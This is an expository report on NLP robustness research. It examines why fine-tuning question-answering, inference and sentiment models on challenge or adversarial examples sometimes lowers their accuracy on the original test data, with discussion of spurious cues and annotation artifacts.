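# When training on challenge examples lowers accuracy on the original data

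## Background: two test sets and the cues in training data

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) examined a question-answering model that did well on ordinary passages but badly on passages with a misleading sentence added. Training it further on 400 of the altered passages closed more than 60% of the gap between the two scores, but lowered the score on ordinary passages by about 7%.

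Results like this are common, but in other experiments of the same design, accuracy on the original test set hardly changed. The usual explanation for a drop is that the original training data contain patterns that let a model guess the right answer without doing the task, and the challenge examples make those patterns useless. If so, part of the original accuracy was never evidence of the ability being tested, and losing it may not matter much. But accuracy can also fall because the model forgets some of what it learned, or because the challenge examples have odd patterns of their own.

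### The three tasks

Most of the experiments use one of three tasks. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

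These sentences come from the instructions given to the paid online workers who wrote the Stanford corpus, SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The three labels are therefore about equally common among the 570,152 pairs, and a blind guess is right about a third of the time. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, another 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations.

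In extractive question answering, the model reads a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. The standard dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Exact match counts the answers that agree word for word with a human answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that are in the human answer, and recall, the share of the human answer's words that are in the model's answer. If the human answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 (articles do not count), and F1 is about 0.67.

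Sentiment classification is the simpler task of labeling a review positive or negative. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which researchers usually call IMDb. It has 25,000 strongly worded film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. For example, a review with the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and a rating of 3 stars out of 10 is labeled negative.

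### Training, test sets and distributions

A model of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the function on labelled examples, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from parameters that earlier training produced. In these studies, researchers fine-tune BERT, a network that Google first trained on large amounts of plain text, to do a particular task. They also take a model that already does the task and fine-tune it on a small batch of new examples, as in the opening case.

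Accuracy on the training examples is a poor measure of a model, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a held-out test set, a portion of the data not used for training. SNLI's test set has 10,000 pairs, and none of their captions appear in the training portion. Bowman and colleagues built a word-based classifier that got 99.7% of SNLI's training pairs right but 78.2% of the test pairs.

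Holding examples out guards against memorising but not against peculiarities of the source, since the training and test portions share them. A dataset is a sample from some process, which involves particular texts, writers and instructions. Its distribution is the probability that the process produces each possible example. Two datasets for one task can have quite different distributions. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong inference model of the time, on MultiNLI, and it scored 72.3% on MultiNLI's own test and 60.7% on SNLI's. SNLI is the easier of the two, as the same architecture reaches 86.7% there after training on SNLI. Some differences barely affect accuracy, though. The MultiNLI model still scored 72.1% on five genres absent from its training data.

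In this report, the original distribution is the source of a model's first training set and its standard test set, and original accuracy is the model's score on that held-out test set. A challenge set is a collection of examples built to make models fail where people do not, and challenge accuracy is the model's score on a held-out part of it. Both scores are unweighted averages over the test examples, using F1 for question answering and the share of correct answers for other tasks.

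A difference in distribution does not in itself force a model to trade one score against the other. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers in this field mostly assume each input has one right answer, which is the same in every dataset. Only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Under that assumption, a perfect model would get full marks on both tests. Real models are imperfect, and they get part of their score by using only part of the input.

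### Cues, spurious cues and annotation artifacts

A cue is any input feature that helps predict the label in a given dataset. Its strength is P(label | cue), the share of examples with the cue that have the label. In natural language inference, negation words such as "not" and "nobody" can be cues for contradiction. If the three labels were equally common and negation gave no information, P(contradiction | negation) would be about 1/3. Williams and colleagues found that it is 48% in MultiNLI, so a rule that labels every example with negation a contradiction would be right on nearly half of them. The probability can be far higher for particular phrases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that it is 1.0 for "nobody is" in SNLI. Cues can also be features other than words, such as the length of the hypothesis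 or the number of words it shares with the premise.

Researchers disagree about which cues are spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. They grant that "amazing" appears mostly in favourable reviews, but they attribute this to how reviewers use the word. A competent reader, they argue, knows about negation and sarcasm and would not judge a review by that word alone. In their ideal dataset, P(label | feature) would be the same for every label, whatever the feature.

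Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this groups together correlations that should be kept separate. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in a set of restaurant reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also more fragile. In Eisenstein's toy model, half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, half are positive, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza, so P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, "pizza" correctly predicts positive sentiment 80% of the time. If the reviewers instead prefer sushi by the same amount (α = −0.6), it does so only 20% of the time. The correlation with "amazing" won't reverse like this unless the word changes its meaning.

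Here, a spurious cue is one that predicts the label in one dataset but does not make the label correct, so it may fail in another. This is close to Eisenstein's causal definition and to the one in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), which attributes spurious associations to a common cause of feature and label. Anyone can check the broader definition by counting, but it makes nearly every informative word spurious, and almost any drop in accuracy on the original data would then count as the healthy loss of a spurious cue.

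Negation, the textbook example of a spurious cue, does not fit the narrower definition neatly. Deleting "not" from a hypothesis may well change the correct label, because the word affects the sentence's meaning. Eisenstein concedes that neither definition distinguishes a negation word from the adjective it reverses. The spurious step is inferring "contradiction" from "not" without considering the premise.

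Such cues can enter a dataset through the way people write or label the examples. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls these patterns annotation artifacts. In one SNLI premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that at least three people are on the dock; for neutral, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family; and for contradiction, that she is not taking money for them. Using a vaguer number, adding a purpose and negating something are quick ways to write the three sentences, and workers used them repeatedly. Some habits probably came from the instructions, whose sample answer for entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", two words that became some of the strongest cues for that label. These habits don't make any single example wrong,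 but they make certain words and phrasings more common under one label than under the others.

Gardner and colleagues give a simple model of the process for a task with two labels. Suppose a word would naturally occur equally often with each label, but writers discard a fraction r of the examples that pair it with the disfavoured label. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r). If writers discard half, the word predicts the correct label two thirds of the time. Collecting more data from the same writers does not change this share. The held-out test set has the same share, so a standard test tends to reward a model for using the cue.

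### Kinds of challenge data

Some challenge sets are made by a program that alters existing examples by rule. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The added clause is always true, so every label stays correct. Because every hypothesis now contains "not", P(contradiction | "not") drops to the share of contradictions in the whole set, about a third. A model that learned from such data to ignore "not" would do better on this stress test, but on MultiNLI's own test it would lose any correct answers it had got only from that cue. Liu and colleagues found almost no such loss with this particular stress test. Other stress tests lengthen the premise by adding "and true is true" five times, introduce spelling errors, or generate new pairs about quantities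 by rule. The lengthened examples are odd, but human annotators could still label them. Their labels matched the official ones 85% of the time, which is close to the usual level of agreement for MultiNLI.

The misleading passages in the opening case were also made largely by a program. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) changed names, numbers and other words in a SQuAD question, invented an answer of the right type, combined the altered question and answer into a statement, had crowd workers fix the grammar, and added the statement to the end of the passage. For example, one question asks about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence gives the jersey number of a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had correctly answered John Elway switched to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, average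 F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, though Jia and Liang attributed much of that drop to their scoring, which kept the worst result from up to five versions of each passage.

A counterfactual example is an existing example edited as little as possible so that its correct label changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers do this for IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs. In one review, a "worst ever" scene became the "wildest ever" and 3 stars became 8. Given a premise about students in a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field". More recent work also uses language models to make the edits. In a set that contains each review together with its revision, a word that the editors never added or removed occurs equally often with both labels. P(positive | word) is then exactly 1/2, so the word is no longer a cue, even if nobody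 knew beforehand that it was spurious.

Finally, people can write new examples to fool a particular model. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), a worker reads a passage, writes a question, marks the answer, and immediately sees the model's answer. If the two answers overlap by more than 40% in F1, the model wins and the worker tries again. Only questions that beat the model go into the dataset. (Other teams write all the examples first and then remove those a model gets right, so the writers never see its mistakes.) Workers beat the weakest of three models on 59.4% of attempts and the strongest on 44.0%. The questions that beat the models were also harder for people, with a human F1 of 78.5% on those that beat the weakest model and 73.7% on those that beat the strongest. So "where people do not fail" is a matter of degree for this kind of data. And because the model's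 answers determine which questions are kept, the resulting distribution depends on which model is used.

### Two meanings of a loss

Whether challenge examples lower original accuracy can depend on the baseline, which may be a model trained on the original examples alone or one trained on extra original examples in place of the challenge examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton fine-tuned BERT on about 1,700 ordinary IMDb reviews, and it reached 87.4% on the ordinary test set. Adding counterfactual revisions of those 1,700 reviews raised accuracy to 88.5%, a gain of 1.1 points. Training on 3,400 ordinary reviews instead gave 90.2%, which is 1.7 points higher than the mixed set of the same size.

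The opening case is a loss in the plainer sense, because the model scored lower than it had before. Liu and colleagues tested a model, continued its training on challenge examples alone, and tested it again. The model may have stopped using a spurious cue, or it may have undergone catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains further on different data without the old. Such forgetting is unlikely to explain the BERT figures, because the ordinary reviews stayed in the training set throughout.

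Training on challenge examples can leave a model less accurate on the ordinary test than training on equally many ordinary examples would, even without forgetting or conflict, because an ordinary example carries more information about that test. To measure this shortfall well, the two training sets should differ in as little else as possible. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or in the usual way, gave them all the same passages, and matched the number of questions from each passage. The shortfall is most useful to someone choosing which kind of new examples to collect. Someone repairing a finished model will care more about a fall from its earlier score.

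## Small doses of challenge data given to a trained model

A model can fail a challenge set because that kind of model is unsuited to the examples, or because its training data had too few examples like them. Liu and colleagues wanted an easy way to find out which. They trained the model further on challenge examples and called this inoculation, with the model as the patient and the challenge data as the pathogen.

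Researchers still use the procedure. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), for example, proposes a version of it for studying phrases that make a sentiment classifier fail. (Inoculation prompting, the subject of *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is a different method that happens to share the name.)

### The procedure

Liu and colleagues first tested a trained model on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap. They then drew 1,000 challenge examples at random and took smaller, nested samples from them, so the dose of 100 examples includes every example in the dose of 5.

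Training continues on the challenge examples alone. After each pass through them, the researcher checks the model on the original development set, a portion of the original data reserved for decisions during training. If the score has not improved, the researcher halves the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Training stops after five passes without improvement. Liu and colleagues used original data for these checks to avoid using more challenge examples and to make sure the model did not completely lose its ability to do its first task. Finally, the researcher tests the model on both sets again.

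Liu and colleagues tried several starting learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01 for question answering, and for each dose they reported the one with the best challenge accuracy. This may make the losses on the original data look larger than necessary. Suppose a high learning rate gives 90% on the challenge set and 60% on the original test, while a low one gives 88% and 75%. Almost anyone repairing a model would prefer the low rate, but this rule picks the high one. The stopping rule has the opposite effect because it depends on original accuracy, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

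Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The gap closes and original accuracy holds. They conclude that the original training data lacked variety, since the same model could handle the challenge after seeing a little of it.
- Neither score changes much. They conclude that the model itself has a weakness.
- Original accuracy falls, whether or not challenge accuracy rises. They find this case less clear. They infer that the two distributions contradict each other somehow, perhaps because the labels occur in different proportions or because one dataset has annotation artifacts that the other lacks.

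*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) instead treats a fall in accuracy on the original data as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has adapted too closely to the few challenge examples it was trained on. Of these explanations, only artifacts in the original data would mean that the model's original accuracy was inflated.

### Six challenge sets

In 2019 Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues and to Jia and Liang's misleading SQuAD passages. For the stress tests they used ESIM and the decomposable attention model, a simpler network that ignores word order, both trained on MultiNLI. For SQuAD they used two question-answering models, BiDAF and QANet. All four models are now mainly of historical interest, and none had BERT's pre-training.

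| Challenge set | What is different about the examples | Effect on the gap | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples (ESIM) | Kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples (ESIM) | Kept |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words, such as "ordets" | Little change | Kept |
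| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Kept |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs about quantities | Closed with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (decomposable attention) | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Misleading sentence added to the passage | Over 60% closed with 400 examples (BiDAF) | Fell by about 7% (BiDAF) |

The two models for each task behaved similarly. On word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough, less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data. Because accuracy on the original data held, the models probably learned something narrower than disregarding "not" everywhere, such as disregarding the added clause.

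The evidence for a weakness in the model is stronger for spelling errors than for length mismatch. On length mismatch, ESIM started only 2.5 points below its original score, so it had little to recover. For spelling errors, Liu and colleagues built a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter, and it improved no more than the standard version. The problem therefore goes beyond misspelled words missing from the model's vocabulary.

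Training on the numerical reasoning examples raised accuracy on that challenge set but lowered it on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues doubt that a model can learn arithmetic from 50 examples, and they found that three rules about phrases such as "more than" label 82% of the challenge set correctly. The model most likely learned rules of this kind, which then misled it on MultiNLI. They explain the SQuAD result in a similar way, since the misleading sentence always comes last and a model can learn to ignore the last sentence. In both cases the suspected spurious cue is in the challenge set, so the drops in accuracy are weak evidence that models had been relying on spurious cues in MultiNLI or SQuAD, though they don't rule this out.

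Liu and colleagues also note a limit of their method, which is that if nearly all challenge examples have the same label, the model will simply learn to give that label. They left out a sixth stress test, on antonyms, because every example in it is a contradiction. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100% on that test and about a third on MultiNLI, and we would learn nothing from the result about antonyms or artifacts. The numerical reasoning set avoids this problem because it has exactly 2,532 examples of each label. Several later studies have a milder form of the problem.

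### Looking for inoculation without loss

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, changed the rule for choosing a model. For each dose they fine-tuned several versions of the same model with different settings, and kept the version with the highest average of its two scores:

chosen version = the one that maximizes ½ × (challenge accuracy + original accuracy)

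They called this lossless inoculation, although the rule penalizes a loss of accuracy on the original data without ruling it out. In the invented example above, the rule would select the low learning rate.

Richardson and colleagues took their challenge data from eight sets of sentences generated by rule, six on elementary logic and two on how entailment changes when a more general or more specific word replaces another. In one pair, the premise is that John is taller than Gordon and Erik and that Mitchell is as tall as John, and the hypothesis that Erik is taller than Gordon is neutral. The doses ranged from 50 to 3,000 examples. They did not mix in old data because they wanted a repair that takes minutes, and retraining on more than 900,000 original pairs for every new weakness would be slow.

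BERT came close to the goal. Its average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 98.0% on the logic sets and from 62.8% to 97.8% on the other two, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points, to 83.7%. ESIM lost 5.9 points on MultiNLI and the decomposable attention model lost 6.7, even though the selection rule favoured versions with small losses. Richardson and colleagues add that versions with a poor average score were often prone to catastrophic forgetting, so the choice of settings matters.

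Both older models lost a lot of accuracy on the original data when trained on height comparisons. Decomposable attention treats "John is taller than Gordon" and "Gordon is taller than John" as the same collection of words, so it cannot learn the task properly. Training may then change its parameters a lot for little benefit. In that case, the loss of accuracy would not depend on any spurious cue in MultiNLI.

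Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, returned to Jia and Liang's misleading passages with ELECTRA-small, a small pre-trained model of BERT's general type. They made only one pass through 700 randomly chosen examples. F1 on the misleading passages rose from 71.0% to 81.3%, which closes about two thirds of the gap, and F1 on SQuAD fell from 86.3% to 84.2%. The repair was thus about as large as BiDAF's, but the loss was about two points. The newer model, the single pass or both could be responsible. (Choosing the 500 examples that the model found most ambiguous gave a better repair and a slightly larger loss.)

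They also shuffled the sentences in each misleading passage, so that the added sentence could be anywhere. F1 rose by 4.9 points on the shuffled passages, compared with 10.3 on the unshuffled ones. About half of the improvement seems to have depended on the position of the added sentence, so the model must also have learned something besides ignoring the end of the passage. These gains may be somewhat too high, because Chen and Tanrikulu do not describe holding out any of the 1,787 misleading passages for testing.

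F1 also fell on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions from other sources, from 49.8% to 48.0%, nearly as much as on SQuAD. If the model had only stopped using a cue found only in SQuAD, its accuracy on TriviaQA should not have dropped. Either the two datasets share the cue, which is possible, or the extra training did some general damage to the model.

### Challenge data without contradictions

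The warning about skewed labels also applies when no label dominates but one is missing. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, wrote sentence pairs that test whether a model knows how "not" affects entailment. "The three children are not holding plants" entails that they are not holding flowers, while the reversed pair is neutral. Half of the pairs are entailments, half are neutral, and none are contradictions.

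Models trained on SNLI did worse than guessing on these pairs. BERT got 2.2% of them right, apparently because it answered as if "not" were absent. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, so the models had little chance to learn how to handle such pairs. Geiger and colleagues then inoculated four models, again choosing versions by the average of the two scores. They tested these models on pairs with nouns that were not in the challenge training data.

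| Model | New pairs, before | New pairs, after | SNLI, before | SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 22.9 | 95.5 | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | 37.9 | 93.5 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | 39.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

ESIM's loss of 31 points is the largest in any of these studies. A third of SNLI's test pairs are contradictions. If ESIM had stopped giving that label and otherwise performed as before, it would have scored about 2/3 × 87.9 = 58.6%, close to its actual score of 56.9%. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Geiger and colleagues do not report accuracy for each label. BERT lost only 0.3 points after training on the same kind of data, so a missing label need not do much harm. It is not clear why BERT lost so little.

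### Tables, and a missing neutral label

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) reports losses that seem at first to be better evidence of spurious cues. The researchers studied natural language inference with a table as the premise, using INFOTABS, a dataset of 23,738 pairs. Each pair combines a Wikipedia infobox with a hypothesis written by a crowd worker. One infobox describes the album *Breakfast in America* and gives its length as 46:06. It entails that the album is 46 minutes long, contradicts the claim that the album came out at the end of 1979, and is neutral on whether the album has six tracks. The researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on INFOTABS.

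Two results gave good reason to suspect artifacts. A hypothesis-only model, which never sees the table, scored 60.5% on the standard test set, compared with 74.9% for the full model. When Gupta and colleagues deleted the rows that a hypothesis depended on, the right answer became neutral, but the full model did not switch to neutral in more than 70% of the cases where it had answered entailment or contradiction.

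They made two kinds of challenge data. For the first, they edited the hypothesis. Changing 46 minutes to 56 turns an entailment into a contradiction, and adding "not" to the claim about 1979 turns a contradiction into an entailment. Other edits keep the label. For the second, they edited the table to make it counterfactual, for example by giving the album the 125-minute length of the film *Bridesmaids*. Some of these table edits also keep the label, and others flip it.

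In an experiment on INFOTABS, researchers inoculated a trained model by fine-tuning it on nested samples of 100, 200 and 300 challenge examples. They tried three learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the original development set, so the objection to the 2019 study's choice of learning rate does not apply. The model still lost accuracy on all three INFOTABS test sets.

| Test set | Before | After 300 edited hypotheses | After 300 counterfactual tables |
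|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.88 | 67.24 | 67.34 |
| Hypotheses with small adversarial changes | 65.55 | 61.84 | 62.23 |
| Tables on other topics | 64.94 | 58.62 | 57.58 |

With edited hypotheses, nearly all of the drop in the standard score came with the first 100 examples, which lowered it to 67.44%. The benefits were modest. After those 100 examples, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% on test hypotheses edited to flip the label, but fell from 69.6% to 65.7% on those edited to keep it. After 300 examples with counterfactual tables, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 52.1% on label-flipped examples and from 69.7% to 74.2% on label-preserving ones.

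Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model exploits artifacts in the original data that it cannot exploit in the challenge data, and vice versa. Their results can be used to test this explanation. They avoided editing neutral examples, because such examples usually need information from outside the table. They describe both collections as built from entailments and contradictions, and they score them without neutral examples. The model therefore seems to have trained for up to 30 passes on data with no neutral examples. However, they do not list the labels in the samples of 100, 200 and 300, and one of their illustrations shows neutral hypotheses beside a table with a swapped title.

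They also report accuracy on unedited test examples that are not neutral. After 100 edited hypotheses, it fell only from 68.94% to 68.05%. The standard test set has equally many examples of each label, according to Shankarampeta, Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training*. Overall accuracy is therefore two thirds of the non-neutral accuracy plus one third of the neutral accuracy, which gives

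neutral accuracy = 3 × overall accuracy − 2 × non-neutral accuracy

The estimated accuracy on neutral examples is 3 × 74.88 − 2 × 68.94 = 86.8% before inoculation and 3 × 67.44 − 2 × 68.05 = 66.2% after it. This drop of about 20 points accounts for roughly nine tenths of the overall loss. The estimate is rough because the non-neutral figure comes from the 967 of 1,200 examples that the researchers could edit. Still, a model that had learned to answer "neutral" less often would produce this pattern whether or not INFOTABS has artifacts. If the model had stopped relying on artifacts in the wording of entailments and contradictions, its accuracy on those examples should have fallen, but it fell by only 0.9 points.

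With 100 counterfactual tables, however, accuracy on unedited non-neutral examples fell from 71.99% to 66.05%, and with 300 it fell to 65.59%. The same formula gives a drop on neutral examples of about 4 points with 100 tables and 10 points with 300. The missing neutral label may well explain part of the overall loss, but it can't easily explain the six points lost on labels that the fine-tuning data did contain.

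The explanation by cues has more support here. RoBERTa's pre-training text included Wikipedia, the source of the tables. A remembered fact usually matches a genuine table and often conflicts with a counterfactual one. Memory is therefore a spurious cue in this report's sense, because the correct label depends on the table. Gupta and colleagues found that, before inoculation, the full model was right with the genuine table and wrong with the counterfactual one on 11.8% of the test examples, while the hypothesis-only model was wrong. They attributed these errors to remembered facts, because cues in the hypothesis could not have produced the right answer. On another 33.1%, the full model showed the same pattern but the hypothesis-only model was right, so cues in the wording may also have helped. Training on counterfactual tables would discourage the model from relying on remembered facts and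 wording cues, both of which had helped it answer correctly on the standard test.

When the annotators cross-checked the label-flipped tables made from training examples, they confirmed only 88% of the labels, and wrong labels can damage a model too. The experiment also has no control in which the model trains further on 300 unedited entailments and contradictions, so it is hard to say how much of the six points is due to the edits and how much to the extra training.

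### Which edits cause a loss

A larger experiment on INFOTABS supports the explanation by label proportions. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) inoculated RoBERTa-large with 500 examples of each of five edits to the hypothesis, one edit at a time. They adapted the edits from Shankarampeta and colleagues, whose description of each edit's effect on the labels is in the second column.

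| Edit | Effect on the labels | Accuracy on the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.72 |
| Typing errors | None | 75.28 |
| Paraphrase | None | 73.56 |
| Negation | Entailment becomes contradiction; neutral stays | 66.94 |
| Different number | Entailment becomes contradiction; others stay | 62.06 |
| Different place | Entailment becomes contradiction; others stay | 55.78 |

Only the edits that change the labels lowered original accuracy. If the later study followed the same labelling rules, its number and place edits contained no entailments. Training on changed numbers raised accuracy on changed places from 70.2% to 83.0%, and training on changed places raised accuracy on changed numbers from 67.2% to 84.6%. These gains more likely came from learning to avoid the answer "entailment", which helps on both challenge sets and hurts on a test where a third of the answers are entailments.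 If the model had instead learned to check details in the table more carefully, original accuracy should have risen, but it fell by 11 and 17 points.

The loss was also easy to undo. In another experiment, the model trained on all five sets one after the other, and its accuracy on the standard test depended heavily on which set came last. Accuracy was 74.7% when typing errors came last and 73.4% when paraphrases did, but 61.7% with changed numbers last and 55.0% with changed places last. All four models had seen the same kinds of examples, so the number and place edits cannot have permanently destroyed what the model knew about ordinary tables.

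Mixing the five sets together, with 500 examples of each, left the standard score almost unchanged at 72.6%. Accuracy still rose from 46.9% to 66.1% on negation edits and from 67.2% to 82.0% on changed numbers, but it fell by about three points on tables from other topics. When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues mixed only the negation, number and place edits, the standard score fell to 58.0%, so the protection came from the typing errors and paraphrases. These restore the missing entailments, but they are also very close to ordinary INFOTABS examples, so they may protect the model simply because they resemble its original training data. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. A mixture that included ordinary examples but kept the label proportions skewed would help.

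Recent work more often mixes challenge examples with other training data from the start. In *VAULT* (2025), a language model writes adversarial inference pairs and people check them. Mixing in several thousand of these pairs at a ratio of one to four raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-base from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. RoBERTa-base is the smaller version of the model in the table experiments. The pairs also differ from the earlier challenge sets in many ways, so mixing may not be the only reason that accuracy on the original data rose.

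## Audits: cues that predict the label in one dataset and not in another

When training on challenge examples lowers a model's accuracy on the original data, we can't tell from its scores on the two datasets which cue it stopped or started using. Auditors look for cues in the data by hiding part of the input from a model, writing a few simple rules, or counting how often each word occurs with each label. If any of these methods predicts the label better than guessing, the data contains a cue that a model could use. This doesn't show that a particular model relies on the cue, which is harder to establish.

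### Partial inputs and word counts

In natural language inference the label depends on both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should score about 33%, which is chance. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%, compared with 88.3% when it was given both sentences. Cues in the hypothesis can therefore raise accuracy 37 points above chance, but this doesn't show that the full model gained 37 points from them. Both models must have been right on at least 58% of the examples (70.1 + 88.3 − 100), and the full model may have got those right by comparing the sentences.

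A low score is even harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues added a code word to each sentence in the SNLI pairs. Code word A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with D meant neutral, and A with F meant contradiction. The other code words combined in the same way, so a single code word did not predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can get every label right from the code words, but an audit that uses only one sentence would miss the cue.

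Something similar happens in the real data. When Feng and colleagues gave the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6% and it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For instance, it learned that "The young boy is crying" contradicts a premise whose last noun is "camera", because children in SNLI's premises often smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader, but that is debatable, since people facing a camera usually smile.

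Word counts need no model at all. Gardner and colleagues computed a score for every word in SNLI and each label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, 1/3. The threshold is strict, a z of about 5, because the test was run on 28,000 words. A word that occurs 100 times passes if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore finds common words that occur with one label slightly more often than chance, such as "to" and "for" (neutral) or "near" (entailment), which a ranking by p̂ alone would miss. It also means that a significant result in a large dataset may be a very weak cue.

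To test whether models pick up these leanings, Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI, then gave it single words with the other sentence left empty. For each label, they compared the 50 highest-scoring words with the 50 lowest-scoring. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural. A model may rely on a word when it has no other information and still judge full sentences correctly.

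A more direct test is to find data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. A model that infers contradiction from "not" should do worse on such text. But the new data usually differ in other ways too, as Joshi, Pan and He (2022) show in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They studied word overlap, a cue that suggests entailment when most of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, correctly classified 93.6% of MultiNLI's own high-overlap non-entailments but only 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS, a challenge set with complete overlap. BERT correctly classified 82.5% and 12.9%, respectively.

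Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers". The failures on HANS therefore overstate how much the models rely on overlap. The MultiNLI figures may understate this reliance, since other cues in the MultiNLI pairs could reveal the label.

### "More than" and "less than"

Three rules can label most of the numerical reasoning stress test, the set that lowered models' accuracy on MultiNLI when they were trained on it. Liu and colleagues list the rules with counts for the set's 7,596 pairs, 2,532 for each label.

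| Rule, in order of use | Pairs covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence has "more than" or "less than": contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| The hypothesis has one of the phrases: neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only the premise has one of them: entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

The total is 6,233 correct answers, or 82%. (The paper's appendix once gives the last figure as 2,446, but only 2,466 produces this total.) The second rule is right 95% of the time.

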